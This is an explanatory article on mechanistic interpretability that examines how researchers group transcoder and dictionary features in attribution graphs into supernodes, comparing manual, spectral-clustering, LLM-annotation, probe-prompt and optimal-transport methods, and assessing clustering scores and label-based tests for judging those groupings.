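# Judging whether groupings of model features reflect real computational units

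## What are features, and why do researchers group them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a trained neural network. Researchers want to explain a particular output, such as one answer from a language model, by the internal steps that led to it. The network computes many thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word of text. Researchers split these numbers into units called features, each of which seems to stand for something. There are far too many features to read, so researchers then merge them into a handful of named groups. The finished diagram shows only the groups, so readers may be misled if the groups don't correspond to anything in the model.

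The field's standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorized the answer from a near-identical sentence in its training data. Both processes would produce the same output, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

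### How a dictionary turns activations into features

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one token at a time. It computes each output through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position using simple units called neurons.

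A feature is a unit of a model's internal activity that an analysis treats as one item. It can be a single neuron, but a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Most researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list of activations that can be present more or less strongly. Some still use neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *ADAG*.

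Directions have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a feature dictionary. This is a second, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the arithmetic, which in slightly simplified notation is:

z = f(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the list of input activations, and training sets the numbers in E, D, b and c. The function f turns negative values into zero. Each entry of z is one feature's activation on the current token. The second line rebuilds a list of activations, ĥ, by adding up one direction per active feature, each scaled by that feature's activation. The list z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more. Training penalises the dictionary for rebuilding its target poorly and for having many features active at once. Researchers hope that if a dictionary has many features but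 uses only a few at a time, each feature will have one recognisable job.

Dictionaries differ in what they reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input activations. A transcoder, as introduced by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda in 2024, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of every later layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), reports that an average of 235 of those features are active on a token. It gives a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent, so the reconstruction is far from perfect.

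This training doesn't assign meanings to features, so researchers have to infer them. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a given feature is most active, and look for what the passages have in common. They also look at which output tokens the feature makes more likely. Some features, called output features, have no clear pattern in the text that activates them but reliably push the model towards a certain word. Researchers give these features labels such as "say Austin".

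### What an attribution graph records

A list of active features does not show which ones influenced the output, so researchers draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each position, the candidate output tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the dictionary did not reconstruct. The weight of each edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.

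In an invented example, a Dallas feature has activation 6 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a Texas feature, so the edge between them has weight 3. If the other edges into the Texas feature sum to 1, its total input is 4, and the Dallas feature accounts for three quarters of it. The edges can be added this way because Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a transcoder and fix the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which leaves only linear operations between two features.

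An attribution graph doesn't show why the model's attention moved information from one place to another. It also describes a stand-in model built from the dictionary, and this stand-in may reach the same output as the real model through different steps. Finally, each graph covers only a single run. In their section of *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by several laboratories, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

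The graphs are also very large. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the graph for a short factual prompt usually has 600 to 5,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their graph of the Dallas prompt had 1,182. Researchers therefore prune the graphs by removing the nodes with the least influence on the output. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine nodes in ten and lose a fifth of the behaviour explained, and the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The number of features left depends heavily on the pruning threshold. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, worked with 40 to 80 features per graph at a severe setting and about 585 at a milder one.

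A trained person needs one to two hours to read such a graph by hand, which is tolerable for a case study. But Patel and colleagues wanted to look through 1,000 graphs. That would have taken a researcher at least half a year of working days, so they had a language model do the grouping.

### Sorting the Dallas features into groups

Many of the features in a dictionary are near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", looked for a feature active on all twelve, and found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries tended to divide the contexts even more finely. This is called feature splitting, and it often produces a dozen narrow features where a reader would expect one.

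In the Dallas graph, the idea of a capital city is spread across many features. Lindsey and colleagues found four features that are most active on the exact word "capital". Another is active on "capitals", and also later in questions about state capitals and in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. Another responds to phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. These features differ in what activates them, but on this prompt they all seem to represent "capital", so Lindsey and colleagues put them, with a few others, into one supernode, which is a group of features merged into a single named node of the graph. A grouping is a complete set of such choices. Its groups do not overlap, and it may leave features out.

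The same procedure gave supernodes for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping the features shrinks the graph to a diagram that fits on a page. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", which promotes "say Austin". "Capital" promotes "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". "Texas" and "say a capital" also connect directly to the output. The two-step answer and the memorised answer apparently do not exclude each other, because the graph also contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, bypassing Texas.

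Read as a hypothesis about the model, the diagram is quite specific. It implies that the model represents Texas on the way to its answer, although the word appears nowhere in the prompt, and that it works out "which state" and "what kind of answer" along separate lines that meet late. Researchers test such hypotheses with interventions. An intervention changes the activation of a feature while the model is running and lets the later layers respond. The researcher can set the activation to zero, multiply it by some factor, or replace it with a chosen value, perhaps one that the feature takes on another prompt. To intervene on a supernode is to do this to all its members at once. If the diagram is right, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features and leave "say a capital" roughly where it was, and Lindsey and colleagues did observe this. (Zero is often too gentle in practice.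 Researchers commonly multiply by a negative number to get a visible change in the output, which is a first hint that the features in a group capture only part of the mechanism.)

None of this determines a single set of groups. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a published manual grouping sorts 21 features into five groups, and an automatic grouping by Birardi and Paulo sorts 458 features into eight. Both have groups named "capital", "state" and "Texas". Only the automatic one has a group for Dallas, and the manual one has a group for prepositions followed by place names. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the grouping step is "inherently somewhat subjective".

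### What would make a grouping right?

People may defend a grouping on quite different grounds. One is that it helps a reader. By this standard, a grouping is good if someone studying the diagram gets an accurate gist in reasonable time, and how fine the groups should be depends on what that person wants to know. Patel and colleagues apply this standard in their instructions, which allow features for the surrounding Southern states in the Dallas prompt to go into one group while Texas keeps its own. This grouping can help a reader even if the model does not group Louisiana with Oklahoma. Ameisen and colleagues rely on much the same standard when they decline to score their supernodes, "leaving it to readers to verify for themselves" that the groups make sense.

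Another is that the grouping follows structure in the data. Features have measurable properties, such as the texts that activate them, the directions they write, and their incoming and outgoing edges. If some features resemble each other closely and differ sharply from the rest, a grouping that separates them from the rest reflects structure that was already there. But how closely features resemble each other depends on which property one measures.

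The most demanding meaning is that the model's own computation treats the group as one unit. Roughly, later layers respond to some combined value of the group, such as its total, regardless of which member supplied it. One could then lower one Texas feature, raise another to compensate, and see no change downstream. A promising case comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who found three features active on the word "Digital" in a prompt that asked for an acronym. The three respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but the acronym needs only the initial D, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Those edges may differ in strength, though, so raising one feature might not fully offset lowering another.

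Four features from the Dallas graph suggest that these three approaches don't always give the same answer. The first is a feature for the name "Texas". The second, which Lindsey and colleagues describe, is active on text about law and government in Texas. The third is a "say Austin" feature. The fourth is an odd feature from the late layers that becomes active just before the word "Austin" and makes the model less likely to say it.

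Two groups, "Texas" and "Austin", with two features in each, would suit a reader who wants the gist. If the features are grouped by the texts that activate them, however, the law feature might well leave the Texas group to join features for other legal writing, while the two Austin features would stay together because both become active before the same word. Grouping the features by what they do on this prompt gives a third result. The law feature can go with Texas because its legal side has little bearing on the question, but the two Austin features must be separated because they have opposite effects. If they were amplified as a single group, one would partly cancel the other.

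Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this odd one in late layers. Arora and colleagues, working with neurons in a different model, report that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. They also say it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode should have.

It is unclear whether the third sorting is more accurate than the others. Lindsey and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that the contrary features regulate the model's confidence in its answer. If the contrary Austin feature always rises and falls with the "say Austin" feature, and the output depends only on the difference between them, then the pair might be one unit whose value means "how strongly to favour Austin". If the contrary feature also responds to something else, such as the strength of a rival answer, then there are two units. We cannot tell which is right from an attribution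 graph, because it covers a single prompt, on which each feature has only one value. Seeing whether the two features vary separately would take more than one prompt.

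## How are groups of features formed?

Until recently, researchers formed almost all groups of features by hand, and they could judge similarity differently from one group to the next. Several teams have now automated the grouping, which requires them to state what makes two features similar.

### Grouping by hand

To label a feature, an annotator looks at the passages where it is most active, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the other features it connects to. Early-layer features that respond to a single word and late-layer features that promote a single word are easy to label. Middle-layer features are more abstract and take more work. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable.

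The annotator then merges features into supernodes without a fixed rule. Ameisen and colleagues merge features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar edges, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They generally prefer that the members of a supernode promote each other and that their effects on later nodes have the same sign. They also tried clustering features automatically, by the directions the features write and by the graph's edges, but no automated method produced all the groups they needed.

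This is a reasonable way to draw a readable diagram, but it weakens the diagram as evidence. If the researcher's claim determines which facet matters, and the facet determines the groups, then it isn't surprising that the groups fit the claim. (Interventions can still contradict it, because the researcher doesn't control how the model responds to them.)

Researchers must also decide how to group features with several meanings. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues made one supernode out of features for the name "Michael", an early feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features, which respond to unrelated things. One of these polysemantic features is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They keep such a feature if one of its meanings is relevant to the prompt. This seems reasonable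 because the prompt has nothing to do with synergy, so something about Jordan must have activated the feature. But someone who looked only at the feature's most typical passages would probably put it in a different group, and the automated methods differ on this point.

### Causes and effects on a set of prompts

ADAG, the system from Arora and colleagues, groups features that have similar causes and similar effects on a chosen set of prompts. Arora and colleagues think the evidence annotators usually use has a "locality bias", because it describes a feature by the token where it is active and the token it would promote at that position. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect outputs many tokens later.

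So for each feature f and prompt x they compute two lists, which together make up the feature's attribution profile:

Attr(f, x)ᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Contrib(f, x)ⱼ = f · ∂yⱼ/∂f

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the prompt, in the numerical form the model takes as input, and yⱼ is the model's score for the j-th candidate for the next token. The fractions are rates of change. The first list divides the feature's activation among the tokens of the prompt. The second list estimates how much the feature raises or lowers each candidate's score. As with the edges of an attribution graph, these amounts come from a simplified version of the model.

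ADAG compares two features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Let a be the cosine similarity of the two attribution lists and b that of the two contribution lists, with any negative value set to zero. The similarity of the features on this prompt is the harmonic mean of the two:

s = 2ab / (a + b)

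The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If the two features have opposite effects on the output, b is zero and so is s, however similar their causes are. This should keep the "say Austin" feature from the Dallas graph apart from the late feature that makes "Austin" less likely.

ADAG then averages s over all the prompts on which both features appear. This gives a table S with one number for each pair of features, and a zero for pairs that never appear together. Using many prompts helps because a single graph shows only one value per feature. But some pairs may share only one or two prompts, and their similarity then depends entirely on those.

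The last step is spectral clustering, which treats S as a network in which similar features have strong links. It computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding each feature's total similarity to all the others. The algorithm takes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every feature, and roughly speaking, these are the assignments in which strongly linked features get similar numbers. Every feature now has k coordinates. A standard algorithm called k-means places k centres among the features, assigns each feature to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its features, and repeats this until nothing changes.

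Arora and colleagues chose k by hand, using 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about taking pills. They also wanted to avoid one huge group next to many tiny ones. Groups of similar size make a better diagram, but there is no obvious reason why a model's real units should be similar in size.

If none of the chosen prompts is about synergy, the "synergy" feature's other meaning doesn't affect the calculation here. The feature can then be grouped with the Jordan features if its causes and effects match theirs.

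### Written descriptions

Patel and colleagues stay closer to what human annotators do, but use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI language model, instead of people. The model first describes each feature in 10 to 35 words, based on five passages that activate the feature and on the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. For the Dallas prompt, one description begins "Dallas (city)" and another "say capital city". A third begins "capital (economics)" and describes a feature that activates on the word "capital" in passages about loans and markets.

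GPT-5 mini then groups the features by their descriptions, in three passes:

1. It receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposes named groups, and leaves out the features that seem irrelevant.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50. It adds each one to an existing group or leaves it out, and only rarely starts a new group.
3. It reviews the result, renaming unclear groups, moving misplaced features, merging equivalent groups and dropping irrelevant ones.

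In this method, a language model judges which features belong together from their descriptions, following several pages of instructions rather than a formula for similarity. Some instructions concern what features do. For instance, features that represent a concept, features that promote a word for it and features that suppress it must go into three separate groups. Other instructions are for the reader's benefit. Group names can have at most five words, groups for grammar or punctuation are almost always forbidden, and the stated goal is a graph that highlights "the main intent and meaning of the prompt".

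The annotating model is also given the prompt and the three most likely next tokens in every pass. It has presumably learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it could produce the expected explanation even from weak evidence. Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring it to base group names on the descriptions, not on the prompt or the predicted answer. It's hard to know how well a language model follows this rule.

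The grouping step does not use a feature's layer, position in the prompt or edges, so two features with near-identical descriptions can end up in the same group even if they influence quite different parts of the graph.

Automated grouping also handles secondary meanings differently from grouping by hand. The feature for "capital" in the economic sense is active on the Dallas prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues might well have put it with the other "capital" features. Following the instructions for the third pass would instead put it in a separate group with a name like "capital (general)". The "synergy" feature would probably be grouped less accurately still, because its description may not mention Jordan at all if its five passages are all about synergy.

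### Responses to probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo use a language model too, but only to write test sentences. It picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them with similar wording. Probes for the Dallas prompt include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Birardi and Paulo then measure how active each feature is on every token of every probe, and use fixed rules to group the features based on these measurements.

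One feature shows why the probes help. On the Dallas prompt it is most active on the word "is", so it could be a detector for that verb. On the probes it is also active on "the" and "as", and its highest activation by far is on a "the" just before "capital". The feature apparently promotes the word "capital", and its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

The rules depend on a list of 87 English function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". They treat other words as content words. If a feature peaks on a function word, the rules look for a content word up to seven tokens away, searching forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". They then give the feature the first role in this table whose condition it meets:

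| Role | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes, and on no other token | Active only on "iPhone" |
| Say X | Peaks on function words with a confidence of at least 0.90, is much more active there than on content words, and is in layer 7 or later | Active on "is" where the answer "founder" comes next |
| Relationship | Activity spreads over much of the prompt (median sparsity below 0.45) | Active on most words of prompts about capitals |
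| Concept | Is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks mostly on content words | Active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |
| Review | Meets none of the above, and is left out | |

Sparsity here is the peak activation minus the mean activation, divided by the peak. A feature that is equally active everywhere has a sparsity of 0.

Features with the same role and the same name form a group, so two features count as similar if they respond to the probes in the same way. A content-word feature takes its name from the token on which it is most active, which can split one concept into two groups. The graph for Huckleberry Finn has a group called "Finn" with 64 features and another called "uckleberry" with 65, because the model receives the name as separate tokens. A human annotator would probably have merged them.

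With rules, anyone can trace an assignment back to the threshold that produced it and change the threshold if it seems wrong. But the thresholds come from trial and error on a few pilot graphs, and Birardi and Paulo did not measure how much the groups would change if the thresholds moved by 10 or 20 percent. The word list also ties the method to English. On a French prompt, the method gave incoherent results until they added French function words.

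They explicitly defend keeping features with several meanings. In their view, a feature needs a single clear role only within the family of prompts under study and can have other roles elsewhere. Probes about Jordan and basketball wouldn't mention synergy, so the "synergy" feature could also count as a Jordan feature here.

### Passages that activate a feature

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features from different layers by directly comparing the passages that activate them, without first describing the features in words. Comparing the directions that the features write can mislead, because a direction in layer 3 and a direction in layer 20 belong to different spaces.

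The method runs a large body of text through the model and finds the tokens on which each feature is most active (500 per feature in the main experiments). Each token's weight is its share of the feature's total activation over those tokens. Its location is the model's activations at that token in every layer, joined into one list. Each feature becomes a cloud of weighted points in a space shared by all features.

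The distance between two clouds is their Wasserstein distance. If each cloud is a pile of sand, this is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work means the amount of sand times the distance it travels:

D(i, j) = min Σ π(p, q) · c(p, q)

The sum runs over every point p in the cloud of feature i and every point q in the cloud of feature j. π(p, q) is the amount of sand moved from p to q, and c(p, q) is the distance between them. The minimum is over all plans π that move exactly the right amount out of each p and into each q. Cao and colleagues use straight-line distance for c, and acknowledge that it may not fit the real geometry of a model's activations well.

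Two features can be close by this measure even if they share no passages, as long as the model's activations on their passages are similar. Comparing whole clouds rather than their averages also helps when a feature has two meanings, because its average may lie between them, where there are no passages.

Cao and colleagues start with each feature in its own group, then keep merging the closest groups until a preset number remains. For the Dallas prompt, they reduced 50 features to 7 groups.

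The prompt determines which features go into this procedure but doesn't affect the distances between them. The "synergy" feature would presumably have most of its weight on passages about synergy, far from the other Jordan features. The distances also don't reflect a feature's effect on the output, so this method may well group the two opposed Austin features together.

### Three features, two groupings

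How features are grouped depends heavily on the measure used, as an invented example shows. Suppose three features, A, B and C, are all active on the token "Dallas" in the Dallas prompt and get all their activation from that token. In a large body of text, they are active only in sports reports and travel writing. The candidate answers are "Austin" and "Dallas".

| Feature | Activation in sports reports | Activation in travel writing | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Dallas" |
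|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | +4 | +3 |
| B | 10% | 90% | +4 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 30% | −3 | +4 |

We start with the passages and assume, for simplicity, that all the sports reports are at one location and all the travel writing is at another, 10 units away. Turning A's cloud into C's means moving 10 percent of the sand 10 units, so the distance between them is 1. The same calculation gives a distance of 7 between A and B, and 6 between B and C. If we want two groups, A and C go together and B is alone.

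The features can also be grouped by their causes and effects, as in ADAG. The attribution lists match perfectly, so a is 1 for every pair. For A and B, the cosine similarity of the effects is (4×4 + 3×0) / (5×4) = 0.8, and the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.8 is about 0.89. For A and C, the cosine is (4×(−3) + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0, so their similarity is 0. For B and C, the cosine is negative, which also gives 0. This time A and B are grouped together and C is alone.

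The second grouping is more useful for weakening the answer "Austin", because removing A and B lowers its score by 8, while removing A and C lowers it by only 1. But the table shows effects for only one prompt. On a question about the Dallas football team, A and C might have nearly the same effects and B a different one, which would make the first grouping more useful. If both prompts were in its set, ADAG would average over them, and A would appear moderately similar to both B and C.

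The methods also differ in how they handle features that don't fit well in any group. ADAG and Cao and colleagues' method assign every feature to a group, so such a feature goes into the group it most resembles. The other two methods can leave it out. The features that a grouping leaves out are its unmapped features. On 100 questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' method left out about 40 percent of the transcoder features and, in a separate run on neurons, 78 percent of the neurons. Birardi and Paulo's method left out more than half of the features in the Dallas graph. Omitting them from a diagram implies that they are irrelevant to the answer, although pruning had kept them because they seemed to influence it.

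## Do clustering scores and readable labels pick out the right grouping?

Different methods can sort the same features into different groups, so researchers need a way to choose between the results. The easiest way is to give each grouping a score that doesn't require intervening on the model. Some of these scores depend only on the distances between features. For others, a language model writes a short label describing each group, and the score measures how well a judge can pick out the group's members from that label alone.

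### The silhouette score

A cluster-validity index is a number that scores a grouping, usually from the distances between its items. The best known is the silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987. Each feature gets the value

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The value is close to 1 for a feature that sits much closer to its own group than to any other, around 0 for a feature on the border, and negative for a feature that is closer to another group. A feature alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The score of the whole grouping is the average over all features.

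Suppose four features lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10, with the first two in one group and the last two in another. For the feature at 0, a is 1 and b is (9 + 10)/2 = 9.5, so s = 8.5/9.5, or about 0.89. For the feature at 1, a is 1 and b is 8.5, so s is about 0.88. The other two features have the same scores by symmetry, so the mean is about 0.89. A common rule of thumb is that a score above 0.7 indicates strong clustering.

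Suppose the positions describe the texts that activate the features, and the features at 0 and 1 push the answer in opposite directions, like the two Austin features in the Dallas graph. The silhouette score is still 0.89, because the formula doesn't use the features' effects on the output. Putting these two features in separate groups of one would lower the score to about 0.44, so someone who chose by silhouette would keep them together.

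One could measure distance by effects instead, but the silhouette score can't tell us whether that is the better distance. Take the three invented features A, B and C, where A and C are active in similar passages and A and B have similar causes and effects. If distance in the second case means 1 minus the similarity, the scores are:

| Grouping | Silhouette by passages | Silhouette by causes and effects |
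|---|---|---|
| A with C, B alone | 0.56 | −0.30 |
| A with B, C alone | −0.33 | 0.59 |

Each grouping scores well under the distance that produced it and badly under the other. The small difference between 0.56 and 0.59 is no reason to prefer the second grouping, because the two scores measure different things.

### Other indices and their assumptions

The Davies–Bouldin index represents each group by its centre. Let rᵢ be the average distance from the members of group i to their centre, and mᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of groups i and j. The index takes the largest value of (rᵢ + rⱼ)/mᵢⱼ for each group i over all other groups j, then averages these values. Lower is better, and the four features on the line score 0.11.

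The Calinski–Harabasz index also uses centres:

CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

Here n is the number of features and k is the number of groups. W is the sum of the squared distances from each feature to its group's centre, and B is the sum, over all features, of the squared distance from the feature's group centre to the centre of all the data. Higher values are better, and the four features score 162. For a fixed k, k-means searches for the grouping with the highest value. Both indices assume that a group is a compact ball around its centre, so they can give a poor score to a long or curved group even if a wide gap separates it from everything else.

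The gap statistic helps to choose the number of clusters, k. The spread within clusters, W, tends to fall as k grows, whether or not the data have clusters. Researchers therefore also compute W for artificial data spread evenly over the same range, and look for a k at which the real W is unusually far below the artificial one on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that data without clusters would be evenly spread. Real features could be unevenly spread for other reasons, for instance because two of their measured properties are correlated.

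The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) treats each group as one component of a probability model, usually a bell-shaped cloud:

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data, and p is the number of adjustable values in the model. A lower score is better. The first term penalises extra components, but it grows only with the logarithm of n, while the improvement in fit grows roughly in proportion to n. So if the real groups aren't bell-shaped, the score will favour using several components for a single group when the dataset is large.

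The adjusted Rand index compares two groupings by counting the pairs of features that both put together or both keep apart, then correcting for chance. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score 0 on average. The index weights every pair equally. In the example on the line, the original grouping and the version that separates the opposed features agree on five of the six pairs and have an adjusted Rand index of 0.57, although the pair on which they differ matters most for the answer.

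These assumptions cause trouble in practice. In *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?*, Gagolewski, Bartoszuk and Cena (2022) tested 52 indices on 62 benchmark datasets that experts had already sorted into groups. For each index, they searched for the grouping with the best score. The search's starting points included the experts' groupings, so if it returned a different grouping, that grouping had a better score than the experts'. For many indices, including the silhouette and Davies–Bouldin, the best-scoring groupings often matched the experts' poorly. Optimising Davies–Bouldin usually gave a few huge groups and many tiny ones. Gagolewski and colleagues allow that some indices may still be useful for choosing the number of groups.

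An index can also score the right grouping highest but rank the others badly. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) gives an example from one dataset whose true grouping is known. The silhouette and the Dunn index (the smallest gap between groups divided by the largest group's diameter) both rate the true grouping highest. But across all the candidate groupings, the silhouette's correlation with closeness to the truth is 0.77, while the Dunn index's is 0.04. If the true grouping had not been among the candidates, the silhouette would have led to a fairly good substitute and the Dunn index to a much worse one. For features of a language model, nobody knows whether the right grouping is among the candidates.

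Simpson and colleagues add that every index has some idea of what a cluster is built into it, and anyone who uses the index accepts that idea. Theorists have proposed axioms for quality measures, but quite different indices can satisfy them.

### How ADAG's variants compare

Arora and colleagues used two other measures alongside the silhouette score. They wanted members of a group to behave alike, so they computed the silhouette score from the features' attribution profiles. They wanted groups of similar size, so they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. They also wanted groups that do not mix features with opposite effects, so they counted the pairs within a group whose effects on the candidate answers all have opposite signs.

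They then compared nine variants of their clustering step on questions about state capitals. Some variants replaced the harmonic mean with an ordinary average, some left out the normalisation in the matrix L, and some applied standard algorithms directly to the profiles. Four of them show the pattern:

| Variant | Silhouette, 16 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups | Size variation, 64 groups | Opposed pairs, 64 groups |
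|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (chosen) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average with negatives set to zero, not normalised | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 0.09 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the profiles | −0.06 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

With 64 groups, anyone choosing by silhouette score alone would have picked the second variant. The standard deviation of its group sizes is twice their mean, and in about one in twenty of its within-group pairs, the features work against each other. With 16 groups, three of the rejected variants have a slightly higher silhouette score than the chosen one, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to mean much.

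The silhouette still identified the worst methods, though it couldn't identify the best of the others. The three variants that apply standard algorithms directly to the profiles have scores near or below zero, and they also have the most uneven groups and many opposed pairs.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. The chosen variant scores below 0.25, and even 0.25 indicates only weak clustering under the usual rule of thumb. This is little support for sharp boundaries between 64 groups. The features could still have clusters, because high scores are hard to reach when each item has many coordinates.

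The three measures are not independent evidence for the chosen variant. The silhouette uses the same profiles as the clustering. The harmonic mean gives opposed features a similarity of zero, which nearly guarantees a low share of opposed pairs. Counting opposed pairs against a grouping also assumes that opposed features belong to different units, which is an open question. If the "say Austin" feature and the late feature that opposes it form one unit that regulates the model's confidence, a grouping that correctly joins them would score worse.

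### Four, eight, ten or thirteen classes

Birardi and Paulo's method uses rules to give each feature one of four roles. They tested whether these roles correspond to clusters already in the data. They pooled about 8,000 features from prompts about state capitals, books, products and paintings, described each feature by six measurements of its responses to the probe prompts, and ran several clustering algorithms.

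| Method | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| The rules | 4 |
| Silhouette, with hierarchical clustering | 8 |
| BIC, with bell-shaped components | about 10 |
| Density-based clustering | 13 |

All three statistical methods indicate that four groups are too few, but they give different numbers. Density-based clustering finds crowded regions separated by emptier space and leaves out stragglers. It gave 13 clusters with Birardi and Paulo's minimum cluster size of 150 features, but a different minimum might well have given another number. The BIC result depends on the assumption that the groups are bell-shaped, and with 8,000 features, even a modest departure from that shape is enough to justify extra components.

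Birardi and Paulo also compared the roles with the clusters using the adjusted Rand index. It was 0.51 for four k-means clusters and 0.62 for the roughly ten components that the BIC selected. Within single domains, the index for four clusters ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.62 for products. They conclude that their roles are a deliberately coarse version of a finer natural structure. The rise from 0.51 to 0.62 gives this some support, since the index should rise if the ten components mostly subdivide the four roles. However, the rules and the algorithms use the same measurements, so some agreement was likely.

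The check was more informative about the Dictionary role, whose features are supposed to peak on one fixed token. These features fall into two separate regions. The role also includes some early-layer features that have no stable peak and seem to be a different population, so its definition would be a good place to start revising the rules.

Birardi and Paulo also tested how sensitive the roles are to their thresholds. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10 percent changed the role of between 0.05 and 1.5 percent of the features. This means that few features sit near a boundary, but it doesn't show how much the final groups would change.

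None of this is direct evidence about the groups in a finished diagram. Features for "Texas" and for "Dallas" can have the same role and differ only in name. Even if every index had agreed on four roles, we still wouldn't know whether the feature for Texas law belongs in the Texas group.

### Recognising a group from its label

Label-based scores seem closer to what a reader needs. Patel and colleagues computed two such scores on 15 hand-annotated attribution graphs for short prompts such as "Mexico:peso :: US:". A language model condensed the descriptions of each group's features into a single description.

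In the feature detection test, a judge model receives the group's description and ten feature descriptions, and has to find the one that belongs to the group. In the text detection test, it receives ten passages and has to find the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
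|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automated, top 200 features | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automated, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

The full automated run beats the human annotators by 27 points on feature detection, with groups more than five times as large. The other rows make it doubtful that the automated run leads because large groups are easier to recognise. With only the 50 most influential features, the automated groups are smaller than the human ones and still reach 80.8 percent. Going from 50 features to 200 nearly triples group size but adds only about one point. Patel and colleagues also repeated the comparison using only groups with at least three or four members, and the results hardly changed.

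The jump from 82 to 93 percent comes when the pipeline processes every feature, and it may be due more to the wrong options, which are drawn from the leftover features, than to the groups. After a full run, the pipeline has examined and rejected every leftover feature, whereas after a partial run or a human annotation, nobody has tried to place most of them, and some may fit a group well. If 20 out of 550 leftover features concerned Texas, and the judge could only guess between these and the real member of the Texas group, it would be right about 85 percent of the time even if the group were flawless.

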